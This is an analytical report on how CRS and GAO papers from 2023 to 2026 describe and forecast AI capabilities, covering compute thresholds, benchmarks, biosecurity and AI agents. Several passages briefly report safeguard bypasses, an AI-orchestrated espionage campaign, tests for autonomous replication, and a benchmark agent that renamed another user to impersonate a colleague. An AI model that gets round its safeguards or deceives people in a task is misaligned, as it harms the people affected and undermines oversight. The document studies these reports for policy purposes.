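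Elsewhere, R48555 mentions severe harm mainly when discussing legislation. Harris describes a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to test them before release, partly to guard against weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it. She also describes the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Harris does not give CRS's view of how likely these dangers are.

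Of the seven products, the best evidence of a trend appears in the discussion of compute thresholds. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (E.O. 14110) required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Researchers said at the time that this was more than anyone had used. Harris, citing the research organization Epoch AI, reports that by May 2025 many models had passed 10^25 operations and one, xAI's Grok-3, had passed 10^26.

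The White House had set the threshold above every existing model, and developers passed it in less than 19 months. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but the short interval is still relevant to anyone writing a numerical threshold into a new bill. Harris says only in general terms that rules tied to a technology might be too rigid "even in the short term" because AI has been changing so fast. She doesn't estimate when developers would pass a higher threshold, though the dates in her footnotes would have supported a rough guess.

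R48555 cites two company leaders on licensing and the dangers of racing, not on what AI will be able to do. It also mentions a global "race" to develop advanced AI, in which the United States might lose its "historically dominant position." On this point Harris cites the 2025 AI Index's finding that China was catching up, whereas in 2023 she used the index to measure how fast AI was improving.

The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (IF13051, July 1, 2025) gives more attention to the race. Most of the paper is about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had already done, or said it had done. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks, and that V3 cost less than $5.6 million to train. Estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million, about 14 times as much.

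Harris treats all this with caution, using "purported" three times and "reported" or "reportedly" much more often. She explains that the $5.6 million seems to cover only renting the chips, and that buying them would have cost tens of millions of dollars more. The caution is justified because DeepSeek itself supplied both the scores and the cost figure.

Harris is less clear about what the race is for. She writes that people increasingly want to know which country is "winning" a "purported 'AI race,'" and mentions research and the quality of models as measures of the lead. She then turns to US national security priorities and "technological competitiveness." In this account, countries are competing for national position, but Harris describes no end point and doesn't say what the winner would be able to do that the loser couldn't.

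IF13051 doesn't mention AGI, although the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had told Congress seven months earlier that the country should race to build it. Whether the race is to AGI or for competitiveness affects what counts as winning. In a race to AGI, a small lead at the right moment might be decisive, so predicting that moment would be extremely valuable. But countries can trade places for decades in a race for competitiveness, and nobody needs to predict an arrival date.

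Harris reports that DeepSeek's low costs had led some people to question whether companies needed huge data centers, while investors were committing up to $500 billion to the Stargate project in the United States. These positions implied different expectations about how much additional computing power would improve AI, but Harris doesn't say what either side expected AI to be able to do.

### Attacks that have happened and attacks that could

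The paper on AI agents and cyberattacks (IF13151), published by Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler on January 14, 2026, has the clearest example among the seven products of AI doing something alarming. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude in a spying campaign that the Congressional Research Service calls "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack." The paper describes the campaign as an escalation from "vibe hacking," in which people direct the operation themselves. Anthropic had identified vibe hacking a month earlier.

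Theohary and Sayler also report a demonstrated defensive use. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. According to DARPA, the systems fixed real flaws in open-source software faster than human teams "in some cases."

Most of the military uses the paper describes are prospective. Applications "might include" agents that suggest strategy, carry out battlefield tasks or run operations faster than people can. DARPA's AIR program aims to produce AI pilots for air combat beyond visual range, and the planning system Thunderforge "could serve as a decision-support tool." Theohary and Sayler describe the programs' goals but not how close they are to meeting them.

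The wording is least helpful on the most important question, who can now carry out a large attack. Theohary and Sayler state flatly that AI agents let attackers do work that normally takes a team of skilled hackers, so state-sponsored groups and less sophisticated criminals "could potentially perform large-scale attacks." But in the next section they describe such an attack by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. If Anthropic's account is right, state-sponsored groups had already demonstrated the ability, while for less sophisticated criminals it was still a prediction. Using "could potentially" for both hides this difference in evidence from the reader.

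Much of that evidence came from Anthropic, which built the model, detected the attack and published the report. Theohary and Sayler handle this fairly by using "allegedly" and "reportedly" and including a sentence on other researchers' doubts. Those doubts matter for forecasting because if people did more of the work than Anthropic thought, fully automated attacks were further away than the 80% to 90% figure suggests.

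CRS updated the paper on February 3 only to address a cybersecurity law that had since expired, and left the account of what AI can do unchanged. Legis1, a political news and data service, mentions another update in July. Its summary still includes the attack, the Pentagon programs and the statement about what criminal groups "could" do.

On future AI capability, Theohary and Sayler refer Congress to the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, whose study of AGI isn't due until January 2027. They write that Members may consider the implications of its findings.

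### Executive Order 14409 and testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (IF13268, July 9, 2026) explains it to Congress. The order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get them.

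Agencies first develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. They use the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model," a term they had until August 1 to define. Then they look for ways someone could use the model to attack or defend computer systems.

IF13268 mostly discusses what the government might learn about AI models and says very little about what the models can do. Officials are to assess how advanced AI "might be used" in cyber operations. The paper hedges twice in stating that the review "may increase the potential for" catching weaknesses early. Because the tests are classified, most of the evidence they produce probably won't appear in a public CRS paper.

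Only the final sentence of the paper describes an ability that a model had already shown. CRS mentions there that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model "showing advanced cyber capabilities." CRS uses this as an example of a different policy approach and doesn't say what the model did.

CRS is more specific about how the order might fail. It says the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. CRS doesn't say how likely these problems are, but a committee could check for all of them a year later, so they are more useful than a general remark that the order's effects are uncertain.

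CRS says Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach, or whether safety and security concerns "warrant the establishment of federal requirements" for testing some models before release. The answer depends largely on how dangerous the next few generations of models will be when they come out. A voluntary review might be enough if they are only slightly better at hacking than current models, but if one of them could disable a power grid, even one developer's refusal to take part would matter a great deal. CRS doesn't say which case is more likely.

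Asking about tests is reasonable, because an agency that can examine every new model has less need to predict what each one will do. But Congress would have to act well before a dangerous model exists, because agencies need time to hire testers and design the tests. Someone therefore still has to guess how much testing the government will need in two years. CRS points out that the order depends on existing funding and leaves it unclear what resources the benchmarking would need.

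### How the biosecurity paper changed in four months

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) published *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (IF13269) on July 16, 2026, and updated it on November 16. The two versions show how CRS's language about capability can shift in four months.

In July, CRS wrote in the opening paragraph of a paper that AI "could be used" with biological design tools to help create drugs, and called such uses "potential capabilities." In the November version, CRS wrote that AI "is being used" for this, and dropped "potential." CRS was probably bringing the opening into line with the rest of the paper rather than reporting an advance in AI, because the next paragraph of the July version already said that researchers were using AI to design new chemical structures for drug discovery.

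Some of the wording on misuse became more cautious. The July version emphasizes AI's ability to design new DNA sequences that could be dangerous and that current screening tools might not detect. The November version lists this ability as one of the things that the concerns "could include."

The November version also omits a quotation that CRS had included in July. Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had said in June that innovation was "still really in the domain of human beings right now." CRS doesn't explain the omission, but it may have needed the space to describe two new White House policies.

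Without Doudna, the paper's account of the scientific debate is rather thin. Some developers and other proponents argue that AI "will increase the speed of scientific advancements," while others play down "the capabilities of AI's current applications." Somebody could easily hold both views, since the first is about the future and the second is about the present.

In November, CRS added a September 2026 report by Anthropic on people who had got around the biological safeguards in its models. CRS notes that Anthropic described the people as "working scientists" and didn't claim that they meant any harm. The report is evidence that users can evade the safeguards, but it doesn't show that a model has helped anyone make a weapon.

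Both versions also list the risks that AI companies plan for. OpenAI's framework and a policy proposal from Anthropic both cover loss of control, and Anthropic's also covers automated research and development. CRS doesn't explain either term, so a member of Congress may not realize that "loss of control" means AI that people can no longer direct, and that "automated research and development" means AI that does the work of improving AI. Whether these two possibilities will happen are two of the biggest questions about future capability.

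### Questions in place of predictions

All seven products end with matters for Congress to consider. Harris originally wrote many of hers as direct questions, asking in June 2023 whether Congress should restrict generative AI in high-risk settings such as mental health therapy. The 2025 version says Congress "might consider whether" such uses need restrictions, and its heading is "Considerations for Congress" instead of "Potential Questions for Congress." Theohary and Sayler still asked direct questions in 2026, such as whether testing partnerships between AI companies and the Commerce Department should be mandatory.

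Posing questions suits CRS, which doesn't recommend policies. But few members of Congress could answer these questions without some view of what AI will be able to do, so CRS in effect leaves the forecast to them.

| CRS product | A question for Congress | What a member would have to judge about future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, IF12426, June 2023 | Should the government support or require independent testing? | Whether companies will notice new abilities on their own |
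| Congressional Research Service, R47644, August 2023 | How can Congress support innovation and still limit present and future harms? | Which harms are coming, and how soon |
| Congressional Research Service, R48555, June 2025 | Are existing agency powers enough? | Whether new systems will cause problems that no agency covers |
| Congressional Research Service, IF13051, July 2025 | How much should the public and private sectors invest? | How much more computing power will improve AI |
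| Congressional Research Service, IF13151, January 2026 | Should testing partnerships be mandatory? | How soon agents could attack without much human help |
| Congressional Research Service, IF13268, July 2026 | Should some models need testing before release? | How dangerous the next models will be when they come out |
| Congressional Research Service, IF13269, November 2026 | Are current biosecurity policies sufficient? | Whether AI will design organisms or toxins that work |

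The question in the biosecurity paper is typical. It is one long sentence that starts with "Given these uncertainties," which refers to the lines just before it. There, CRS says that AI's biological designs may not be viable and may not present a risk, and that research with both good and harmful uses can be hard to evaluate. The most specific doubt is about whether there is any danger. CRS doesn't mention that AI might also turn out to be better at biological design than people expect.

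Next comes "Congress may consider." Congress may consider anything, so these words don't tell a member whether the matter is urgent.

CRS says Congress may consider "whether current federal policies and oversight are sufficient," but it gives no year and describes no future model. The policies might be adequate for the models of November 2026 and far too weak for a model that could guide an untrained person through making a virus. Two members of Congress could therefore read the same sentence, imagine different systems and reach opposite answers.

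The policies are supposed to address "potential biosecurity concerns." CRS has just described the researchers and companies that already have these concerns, so only the harm is potential. If CRS had asked more precisely about the chance of harm, it would have been obvious that the paper gives no estimate of it.

The alternative is "to pursue further action," for example through new policies or regulatory powers. CRS then lists specific options, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which scientists and AI companies had requested in an open letter. It doesn't say what AI capabilities would make any of these options necessary.

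The sentence is identical in the July and November versions. In July, CRS couldn't determine whether the White House had replaced two biosecurity policies from 2024. By November, the White House had issued new policies on high-risk research and DNA screening, so "current federal policies" referred to different policies in the two versions.

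## What do GAO's generative AI assessments say about future capability?

GAO is more open than CRS about why it can't predict what AI will do. Its Spotlights on generative AI (June 2023) and malicious use (December 2025) and its two question-and-answer reports from 2024 give no date or probability for any future capability. But across its work on generative AI, GAO has named three sources of uncertainty: the technology changes quickly, companies keep important data to themselves, and the tests for measuring AI are weak. More access to the companies would remove only some of this uncertainty.

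### What "mature" meant in June 2023

GAO published its first generative AI Spotlight (GAO-23-106782) on June 13, 2023, four days after CRS's first overview. Under the heading "How mature is it?", GAO wrote that advanced chatbots, virtual assistants and translation tools "are mature generative AI systems in widespread use." It added that newer systems had reached more than 100 million users and that a research hospital was trying out a program to answer patients' questions.

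This evidence shows that generative AI was popular, not that it was reliable or had stopped changing. GAO warns in the same Spotlight that these systems produce "hallucinations," false answers that seem credible. The word "mature" could also mislead readers about how much chatbots would still change, since less than two years later CRS was describing models that reason in steps. GAO says that more computing power had expanded what generative AI could do, but not whether it would keep doing so.

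GAO also states without qualification that generative AI systems "are not cognitive and lack human judgment." It doesn't explain what a system would have to do to count as cognitive, so it's hard to say what would change its view. Two years of progress hadn't changed it by July 2025, when GAO used nearly the same words in a report on federal agencies and added "despite continued growth in capabilities." The statement describes current systems, but a congressional reader could easily take it as a permanent limit. CRS's February 2026 definition of AGI as a system "capable of human-level cognition" makes this worse, because someone who read both would conclude that current AI has made no progress toward AGI.

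The Spotlight's best evidence of usefulness comes from "multiple studies and working papers" that found generative AI speeds up administrative tasks and programming, although users may need to edit the results. GAO's claim that the technology "may dramatically increase productivity" across much of society goes well beyond this evidence, because workers can finish one task faster without their industry producing much more, especially if someone has to check the output.

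GAO wrote that generative AI "may" produce code for more effective cyberattacks, even for attackers with limited programming skills. CRS made a similarly tentative statement about less sophisticated criminals in January 2026, using the word "could."

### Larger models and surprises

GAO's first linked report (GAO-24-106946, June 20, 2024) is more useful to a forecaster. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey requested it. GAO interviewed eight developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI), all of which had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. It also searched for government reports, conference papers and scholarly publications from 2022 through 2024. The report cites a few unnamed experts, but its methods section describes interviews only with the companies, which had a commercial interest in AI.

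GAO says that models generally perform better when developers make them larger and train them on more or better data. That would support a forecast that AI will keep improving if companies keep building larger models, but two other passages in the report make this forecast less certain.

GAO says that "emergent" abilities, which people wouldn't predict by extrapolating from smaller models, may not become apparent until developers have finished or released a model. CRS had described much the same thing a year earlier as "capability overhang." But GAO adds in an endnote that some experts attribute the apparent surprises to the choice of metrics.

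GAO doesn't explain the endnote, but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose a math problem takes ten steps and a test gives credit only for the right final answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves about 35%, and at 98% about 82%. Gradual improvement at each step therefore produces a jump in the test score.

If those experts are right, developers could predict many of the surprises by measuring progress in smaller steps. Otherwise, even a complete record of past models could be a poor guide to the next one. GAO doesn't take a side. The jump matters to users either way, because a model that solves 82% of someone's problems might be useful, while one that solves 3% is not.

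In the other passage, GAO charts how much computing power developers have used to train notable systems and warns that sustaining the current growth rate "may present challenges." It mentions cost, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of managing training across many processors. In response, companies were exploring specialized chips, more chip production and cloud services.

These doubts were reasonable, but GAO doesn't say when the obstacles might slow progress, or by how much. Growth continued the following year, when xAI's Grok-3 passed the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order, as CRS noted in its 2025 report on regulation.

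GAO and CRS also gave Congress very different estimates of what it costs to train a model. GAO wrote in June 2024 that training a large model "may cost several hundred million dollars." Ten months later, CRS's overview put the cost of training a model at "millions to tens of millions." They may have had different models in mind, since GAO was writing about large ones, but the difference affects how much further a reader would expect companies to be able to scale up.

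### Future uses that GAO did not check

The June 2024 report ends with possible uses of generative AI in software engineering, business, education and health care. GAO says it drew these from a literature review of "future applications" and "did not independently confirm these capabilities or assess the maturity" of the applications. It chose the four fields because its search found a lot of material on them, so the list reflects what researchers were writing about and may not show where AI will matter most.

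Few readers who notice the disclaimer would mistake the list for a forecast, but GAO's wording gives about the same status to existing product features and much bolder ideas. GAO writes that generative AI "has the potential" to generate new software, although its own table of models available in April 2024 lists seven that can turn text into code. It also writes that generative AI "may" manage investment portfolios "without significant human involvement," which would require a great deal of trust in a system that can produce false information.

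GAO qualifies the bolder claims only once, citing an expert who told the agency that many generative AI products need trained staff to supervise them and prevent bad outcomes in unusual cases. GAO puts this caveat before the list and doesn't apply it to particular uses. It would have been most useful next to the claim about investment portfolios.

The table of models also doesn't list turning text into code as a capability of Code Llama, which Meta built for programming. GAO compiled the table from public information, so it records what companies had announced rather than what GAO or anyone else had tested.

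### Testing and marketing in the October 2024 report

GAO's second linked report (GAO-25-107651, October 22, 2024) covers how developers test and protect their models and draws on the same eight companies. It lists five benchmarks that developers use, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and GPQA (graduate-level questions). According to GAO, developers may publish competitors' scores alongside their own to highlight areas where their models do better.

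GAO reports two weaknesses that researchers had found in benchmarks. Evaluation has no common standards, which makes the results hard to interpret. For example, one company could give its model a single attempt at each question while another reports the best of several attempts. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so the model may have seen the answers.

Leaks can distort a score a lot. If a model has memorized the answers to half the questions and scores 80% overall, it got only 60% of the unfamiliar questions right. A forecaster who didn't know about the leak would overestimate the model's current ability and might also see rapid progress where there was none.

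A third problem is that models can score so high on a test that it no longer measures further progress. CRS raises this, citing the 2024 AI Index, but GAO doesn't. The problem matters more for projecting a trend than for choosing between two products, because a buyer can switch to a harder test, while a forecaster needs scores that are comparable from year to year.

GAO says it "did not evaluate the efficacy" of the developers' practices, and adds that nobody may fully know how well they work. It goes further on training data, saying it "cannot evaluate" whether companies' selection processes work, because the companies had not disclosed in detail how they select data to comply with their own safety and privacy policies.

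Some of the tests GAO describes are for dangerous abilities that future models might have. Several developers said they tested for "autonomous replication," which usually means a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. They said they also tested for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GAO doesn't define autonomous replication or report how any model did, so members of Congress can't tell from its account whether any model was close to being able to replicate.

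GAO also found that developers recognize that their models are not fully reliable, but "may not advertise these limitations and instead focus on capabilities" when they release new versions. A forecast based on advertised abilities will probably start too high, which is a good reason to be careful with company announcements and with GAO's own table of models from four months earlier.

### An industrial revolution with no date

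The third linked report, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (GAO-25-107172, April 22, 2025), took longer. According to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Senator Markey's office, 2025), Markey and Peters wrote to GAO nearly two years before the report was published. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network lists the project as running from November 2023 to April 2025. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were new when the project began, and companies were selling reasoning models by the time GAO published the report.

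GAO used a wider range of evidence this time: it interviewed agency officials, industry and academic researchers and others, "held an expert meeting," attended AI conferences, and reviewed documents and literature, as quoted in 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*. GAO could have used the meeting to ask for forecasts, but the project's stated questions were about the environmental and human effects of generative AI and what policymakers could do about them.

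The summary of GAO's April 2025 assessment opens with its boldest statement about the future, that generative AI "could revolutionize entire industries." In June 2024, GAO had attributed this idea to the "excitement and debate" around the technology, but here it made the claim itself. The summary adds that "in the nearer term" the technology may dramatically increase productivity and transform daily tasks.

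This puts productivity first and the revolution later. But "nearer" could mean two years or ten, and GAO's summary doesn't say what AI would have to do better before it could revolutionize an industry. In the next sentence, GAO calls both the benefits and the risks "unknown or unclear," so the passage would be consistent with almost any outcome.

GAO gives two reasons why it is difficult to make definitive statements about the human risks. The technology is changing quickly, and the companies that build it keep some important technical details to themselves. The risks fall into five groups:

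- unsafe systems
- lack of data privacy
- cybersecurity problems
- unintentional bias
- lack of accountability

In a passage on unsafe systems quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, GAO also says that generative AI systems are largely "black boxes" and that "even the designers do not fully understand how the systems generate outputs." As a result, developers and users have limited ability to anticipate safety problems and "can only mitigate problems as they arise."

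This is a much deeper doubt about forecasting than the two reasons in the summary. If a system's designers can't anticipate how it will behave, a GAO analyst with all their documents probably can't either. But GAO slightly overstates the problem. In October it had described developers who test for specific dangers before releasing a model and sometimes delay the release because of what they find. Developers can evidently anticipate some problems, though perhaps not the ones nobody thought to test for.

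### The pace of change in the later work

By July 2025, GAO was treating the speed of change in generative AI as a practical problem for federal agencies. GAO-25-107653 refers to "rapidly emerging capabilities." Officials at four agencies said rapid changes in the technology made it harder to set flexible policies. General Services Administration officials said new developments might come faster than they could update their rules on appropriate use. Energy Department officials had trouble writing policies that fully defined the technology's potential capabilities and limits.

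These comments are useful evidence because they come from people who have to make decisions about AI, but they don't show how fast the technology is improving. An agency that takes a year to approve a policy would fall behind even if AI were improving slowly. GAO also reports that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. More than half of the 2024 uses were still being planned, acquired or developed, so the growth partly reflects what agencies hoped the technology would do for them.

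The Spotlight *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (GAO-26-108695, December 2025) reports that researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. GAO says that attack tactics and defenses are both "rapidly evolving," which makes it hard to tell whether attackers or defenders will be ahead in a year. It notes that the Spotlight is "subject to revision based on continued advances in science and technology."

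The Spotlight was out of date in at least one respect. GAO wrote that generative AI paired with agents "could" create and deliver phishing emails autonomously, but didn't mention the largely automated spying campaign that had taken place three months earlier, which CRS later described.

### Which doubts would more access remove?

GAO tends to mention its reasons for uncertainty together or in separate reports, without saying which ones Congress could address. Giving GAO or another government body access to companies' training data and internal test results, and letting it test models before release, would help with some of these uncertainties much more than others.

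| What GAO was unsure about | Source | Would access help? |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the training data | GAO, October 2024 | Yes |
| Whether test questions have leaked | GAO, October 2024 | Mostly, because testers could search the training data |
| Whether developers' safeguards work | GAO, October 2024 | Partly; some failures appear only after release |
| How to compare scores without common standards | GAO, October 2024 | Partly; testers could run the same test on every model |
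| Why a model gives a certain answer | MeriTalk, quoting GAO, April 2025 | Very little; the designers don't fully know either |
| What larger models will be able to do | GAO, June 2024 | Somewhat, but not reliably before someone trains them |
| How the technology will change | GAO, April 2025 | Only by giving earlier notice |

Undisclosed data is the easiest of the three problems to solve, at least in principle, because the companies have the information and could share it. GAO says developers treat their training data as proprietary, and an expert told the agency that transparency about the data had worsened. A law could require confidential disclosure to the government, which would avoid some of the companies' objections.

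For forecasting, however, internal test results for models of different sizes would be more useful than a list of training data. Analysts could see whether an ability had improved gradually or appeared suddenly. They could also check whether a supposed jump disappeared when they scored individual steps, which would help settle the dispute in GAO's endnote.

Access would only partly fix weak measurement. Government testers could find leaked questions and give every model the same number of attempts, but they would still need tests that resemble the work Congress cares about. Even an accurate score on grade-school math is weak evidence of whether a model could run a cyberattack or manage someone's savings. Someone has to design those tests and replace them when they become too easy.

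Access would help even less with rapid change. GAO notes that evaluations can lead a developer to delay a release, so for a time the company knows what a new model can do and Congress doesn't. Access could close that gap, but it would give lawmakers only weeks or months of warning about a model that already existed, and many bills take longer than that to pass.

GAO could reduce the effects of rapid change by publishing faster or updating its reports more often, neither of which requires access to confidential information. A 17-month study of generative AI will miss a lot. A Spotlight is much quicker to produce but has little room for detail.

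GAO attributes some of its uncertainty about human risks to secrecy, but the most direct proposal for more disclosure in its April 2025 policy options is about environmental effects. In GAO's summary, the option to improve data collection and reporting comes under environmental effects, where developers could report information such as energy and water use. For human effects, GAO suggests using existing risk frameworks, sharing best practices and setting standards. It says the frameworks could increase public transparency but "may not sufficiently address human effects brought by new technology developments."

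## How does GAO look ahead in its agent, robotics and horizon papers?

GAO's first papers on generative AI gave no dates for future capabilities. In September 2025, its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents (GAO-25-108519) did give one, reporting that "one organization anticipates" agents may make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. Two sentences earlier, it cited "a study" in which the best agent tested could finish only about 30% of software development tasks by itself.

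### Two figures without a source

GAO names neither the organization nor the study. The prediction is almost certainly from Gartner (2024), a research and consulting firm that advises companies on buying and selling technology. Gartner announced it on October 21, 2024, with the same percentage, year and phrase about day-to-day work decisions. The study is very probably a benchmark called TheAgentCompany. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Agent Company* that the best agent could "autonomously perform" 30.3% of the benchmark's tasks "to completion," and GAO uses nearly the same words.

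The Spotlight lists only one reference, a report on AI agents by Helen Toner and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That report can't be the source of the 30% figure because it came out in October 2024, two months before Xu and colleagues first released their paper, and the agent that scored 30.3% ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. It is also unlikely to be the source of the 15% figure, since Gartner announced its prediction in late October 2024. A congressional staff member who wanted to check either number would have had to search for its source.

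| Detail | Original source | GAO's Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the 15% prediction | Gartner | "one organization" |
| How firm it was | "will be made autonomously" | "may make" |
| Starting point | 0% in 2024 | Not given |
| Who ran the 30% test | Xu and colleagues | "a study" |
| What the agents had to do | 175 office tasks, 69 of them in software engineering | "software development tasks" |
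| Which model did best | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given |

Lack of space doesn't explain all of this. Writing "Gartner" instead of "One organization" would have made GAO's sentence a word shorter.

### Gartner's 15 percent

Gartner predicted flatly that agents would make 15% of work decisions in 2028. GAO changed this to "may," probably out of caution, but the change means that no outcome can prove the prediction wrong. If agents make only 2% of those decisions, Gartner's prediction will be wrong but GAO's version won't be. GAO could have expressed its doubts better by repeating Gartner's prediction and adding that Gartner didn't explain how it got the number.

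Gartner's announcement mentions no survey, model or probability behind the figure, and refers clients to a longer report. Gartner's *Research Methodologies*, a general page about the firm's work, describes "proprietary methodologies" that combine data analysis with experts' knowledge and experience. That description could fit a detailed model of how businesses adopt software, or a few analysts agreeing on an estimate.

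It's also unclear what Gartner was counting. Suppose a shop's AI agent approves 999 refunds in a day and the owner makes one decision, to close the shop. The agent made 99.9% of the decisions, but the owner made the most important one. The starting point of 0% is also odd, at least by GAO's definition of an agent, which includes self-driving cars. Robotaxis were already carrying paying passengers in 2024. Gartner may have been rounding down or using a narrower definition, but it didn't specify which in its announcement.

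Even a more precise version of this prediction would be as much about adoption as about capability. For agents to make 15% of work decisions, employers have to buy them, connect them to existing software and trust them to act. An agent could be good enough to make half of a company's routine decisions but be allowed to make hardly any. GAO put the prediction under "How mature is it?", so readers would naturally take it as a sign of how good agents will be.

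Gartner (2025) repeated the 15% figure on June 25, 2025, in an announcement whose main prediction was that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said that hype was driving most of the projects and that current models weren't mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. Gartner also accused many vendors of "agent washing," or relabeling chatbots and older automation tools as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

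The two predictions are compatible, because the agents in the surviving projects could still make a lot of decisions. But a member of Congress who saw both would better understand how uncertain the business was. GAO's staff included only the optimistic number, though they were probably working on this Spotlight when Gartner made the announcement, since Spotlights take about three months.

The June announcement includes a January 2025 poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organizations had invested significantly in AI agents and 42% said they had invested conservatively. The poll shows how interested these attendees were in agents, but not how many decisions agents will make in 2028.

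The source matters because companies can use the number to sell products and services. AgilePoint's *Agentic AI Among Gartner® Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2025*, a software vendor's promotional page, repeats it next to a line about a digital workforce that doesn't need vacations. Gartner itself sells advice on what to do about agents. These commercial interests don't make the prediction wrong, but readers can't tell from the phrase "one organization" whether it came from a company, a university or a statistics agency.

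Gartner (2026) has since predicted that at least 80% of governments will use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. This is a share of governments, not of decisions, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 15%. A government that used a single agent to sort permit applications would presumably count toward the 80%.

### The 30 percent benchmark

Xu and colleagues built an imitation software company with internal websites for code, files, project tracking and chat. An agent gets a written assignment and works on it through a web browser, a code editor and a command line. It can also message simulated colleagues played by another AI model. One assignment is to fill in a section of a tax form for research credits, using the company's financial records and asking the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

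Each task has checkpoints that are worth points. Short programs do most of the grading, and an AI model helps grade 51 tasks that are harder to check automatically. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53 of the 175 tasks, at an average cost of about $4 per attempt.

GAO wrongly calls these "software development tasks." The imaginary company develops software, but most of the tasks are other office work: 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science and 12 in finance.

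The mistake obscures the finding most useful to Congress. The agents did better on software engineering than on the benchmark overall, so the 30% figure understates how well the best agent could program. They did worst on data science, administration and finance, where many of the models completed no tasks. Xu and colleagues mention trouble with spreadsheets, scanned documents and collecting information from several people. Yet GAO suggests in the same Spotlight that agents could raise productivity by handling routine work "such as data entry." The study GAO cites is evidence that agents weren't ready to do this work reliably.

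The benchmark also fits poorly with GAO's first key takeaway, that current agents "are limited to specific purposes, such as software development." Xu and colleagues gave the same agents programming, personnel and tax work, and the agents failed at most of it because they were unreliable, not because they were built for a single purpose. A better model may therefore be all they need to do these jobs reliably, whereas a single-purpose agent would need a new design first.

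Xu and colleagues didn't test people on the benchmark's tasks, so nobody knows what an experienced office worker would have scored, and GAO's use of "only" is its own judgment. The tasks are also simpler than much real work, because programs had to be able to grade them. Xu and colleagues warn against concluding from the results that agents could take over a whole job.

Besides the completion rate, they report a score with partial credit, which gives some indication of how close the agents came to finishing. A completed task counts as 1, and an unfinished one counts as half the fraction of points earned. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3%, 9 percentage points above its completion rate. The difference came from the 69.7% of tasks it didn't finish, on which it earned about a quarter of the available points on average. So it wasn't usually failing at the last step. If it had been, a small improvement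 in the model might have raised the completion rate quickly.

The study also has some evidence of a trend. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, completed 8.6% of the tasks, compared with 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro less than a year later. Part of the gain may come from the agent software, since Xu and colleagues used a newer version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, reporting this increase would have given Congress a very different impression from "only about 30 percent." Agents have also improved considerably since GAO published the Spotlight.

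GAO rightly warns that many existing testing methods are unsuitable for agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with the systems around it. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark meant to fix this, revealed the sort of behavior GAO worries about. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to consult on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. GAO could have used the benchmark to help answer its question about how to evaluate agents before using them.

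GAO makes one forecast of its own in the Spotlight, that AI "will be able to accomplish more complex tasks across various fields" as it becomes more agentic. GAO doesn't qualify this with "may" or "could," but the statement is nearly true by definition, because GAO describes agents as systems that accomplish complex tasks autonomously. GAO doesn't say how soon AI will become more agentic, or how much more.

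### How GAO chooses technologies ten years out

The horizon reports are supposed to look further ahead. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, found gaps in four of the six kinds of science and technology support that Congress was getting. One of the gaps was in horizon scanning, the search for technologies that will matter later. GAO presents its horizon reports as part of its response to these findings.

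GAO relied on its own scientists and engineers to choose the topics for the first edition, *On the Horizon* (2024) (GAO-25-107542). They looked for technologies that were maturing quickly but might not have attracted popular attention. GAO considered the common method of tracking how often a term appears in publications, but decided it works less well for technologies ten years from maturity. Staff also reviewed scientific literature, interviewed five experts across the three topics, and consulted outside fellows who specialize in foresight.

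These criteria mostly exclude generative AI, which had plenty of popular attention and had already been called mature by GAO in 2023. GAO's *On the Tech Horizon* (2024), a blog post about the first edition, introduces the work by pointing out that AI isn't the only emerging technology that could have dramatic effects. The narrator of GAO's video about the 2026 edition says something similar. The criteria are a sensible way to find things Congress might otherwise miss, but they can also exclude a well-known technology even when no one has a good idea of what it will do in ten years.

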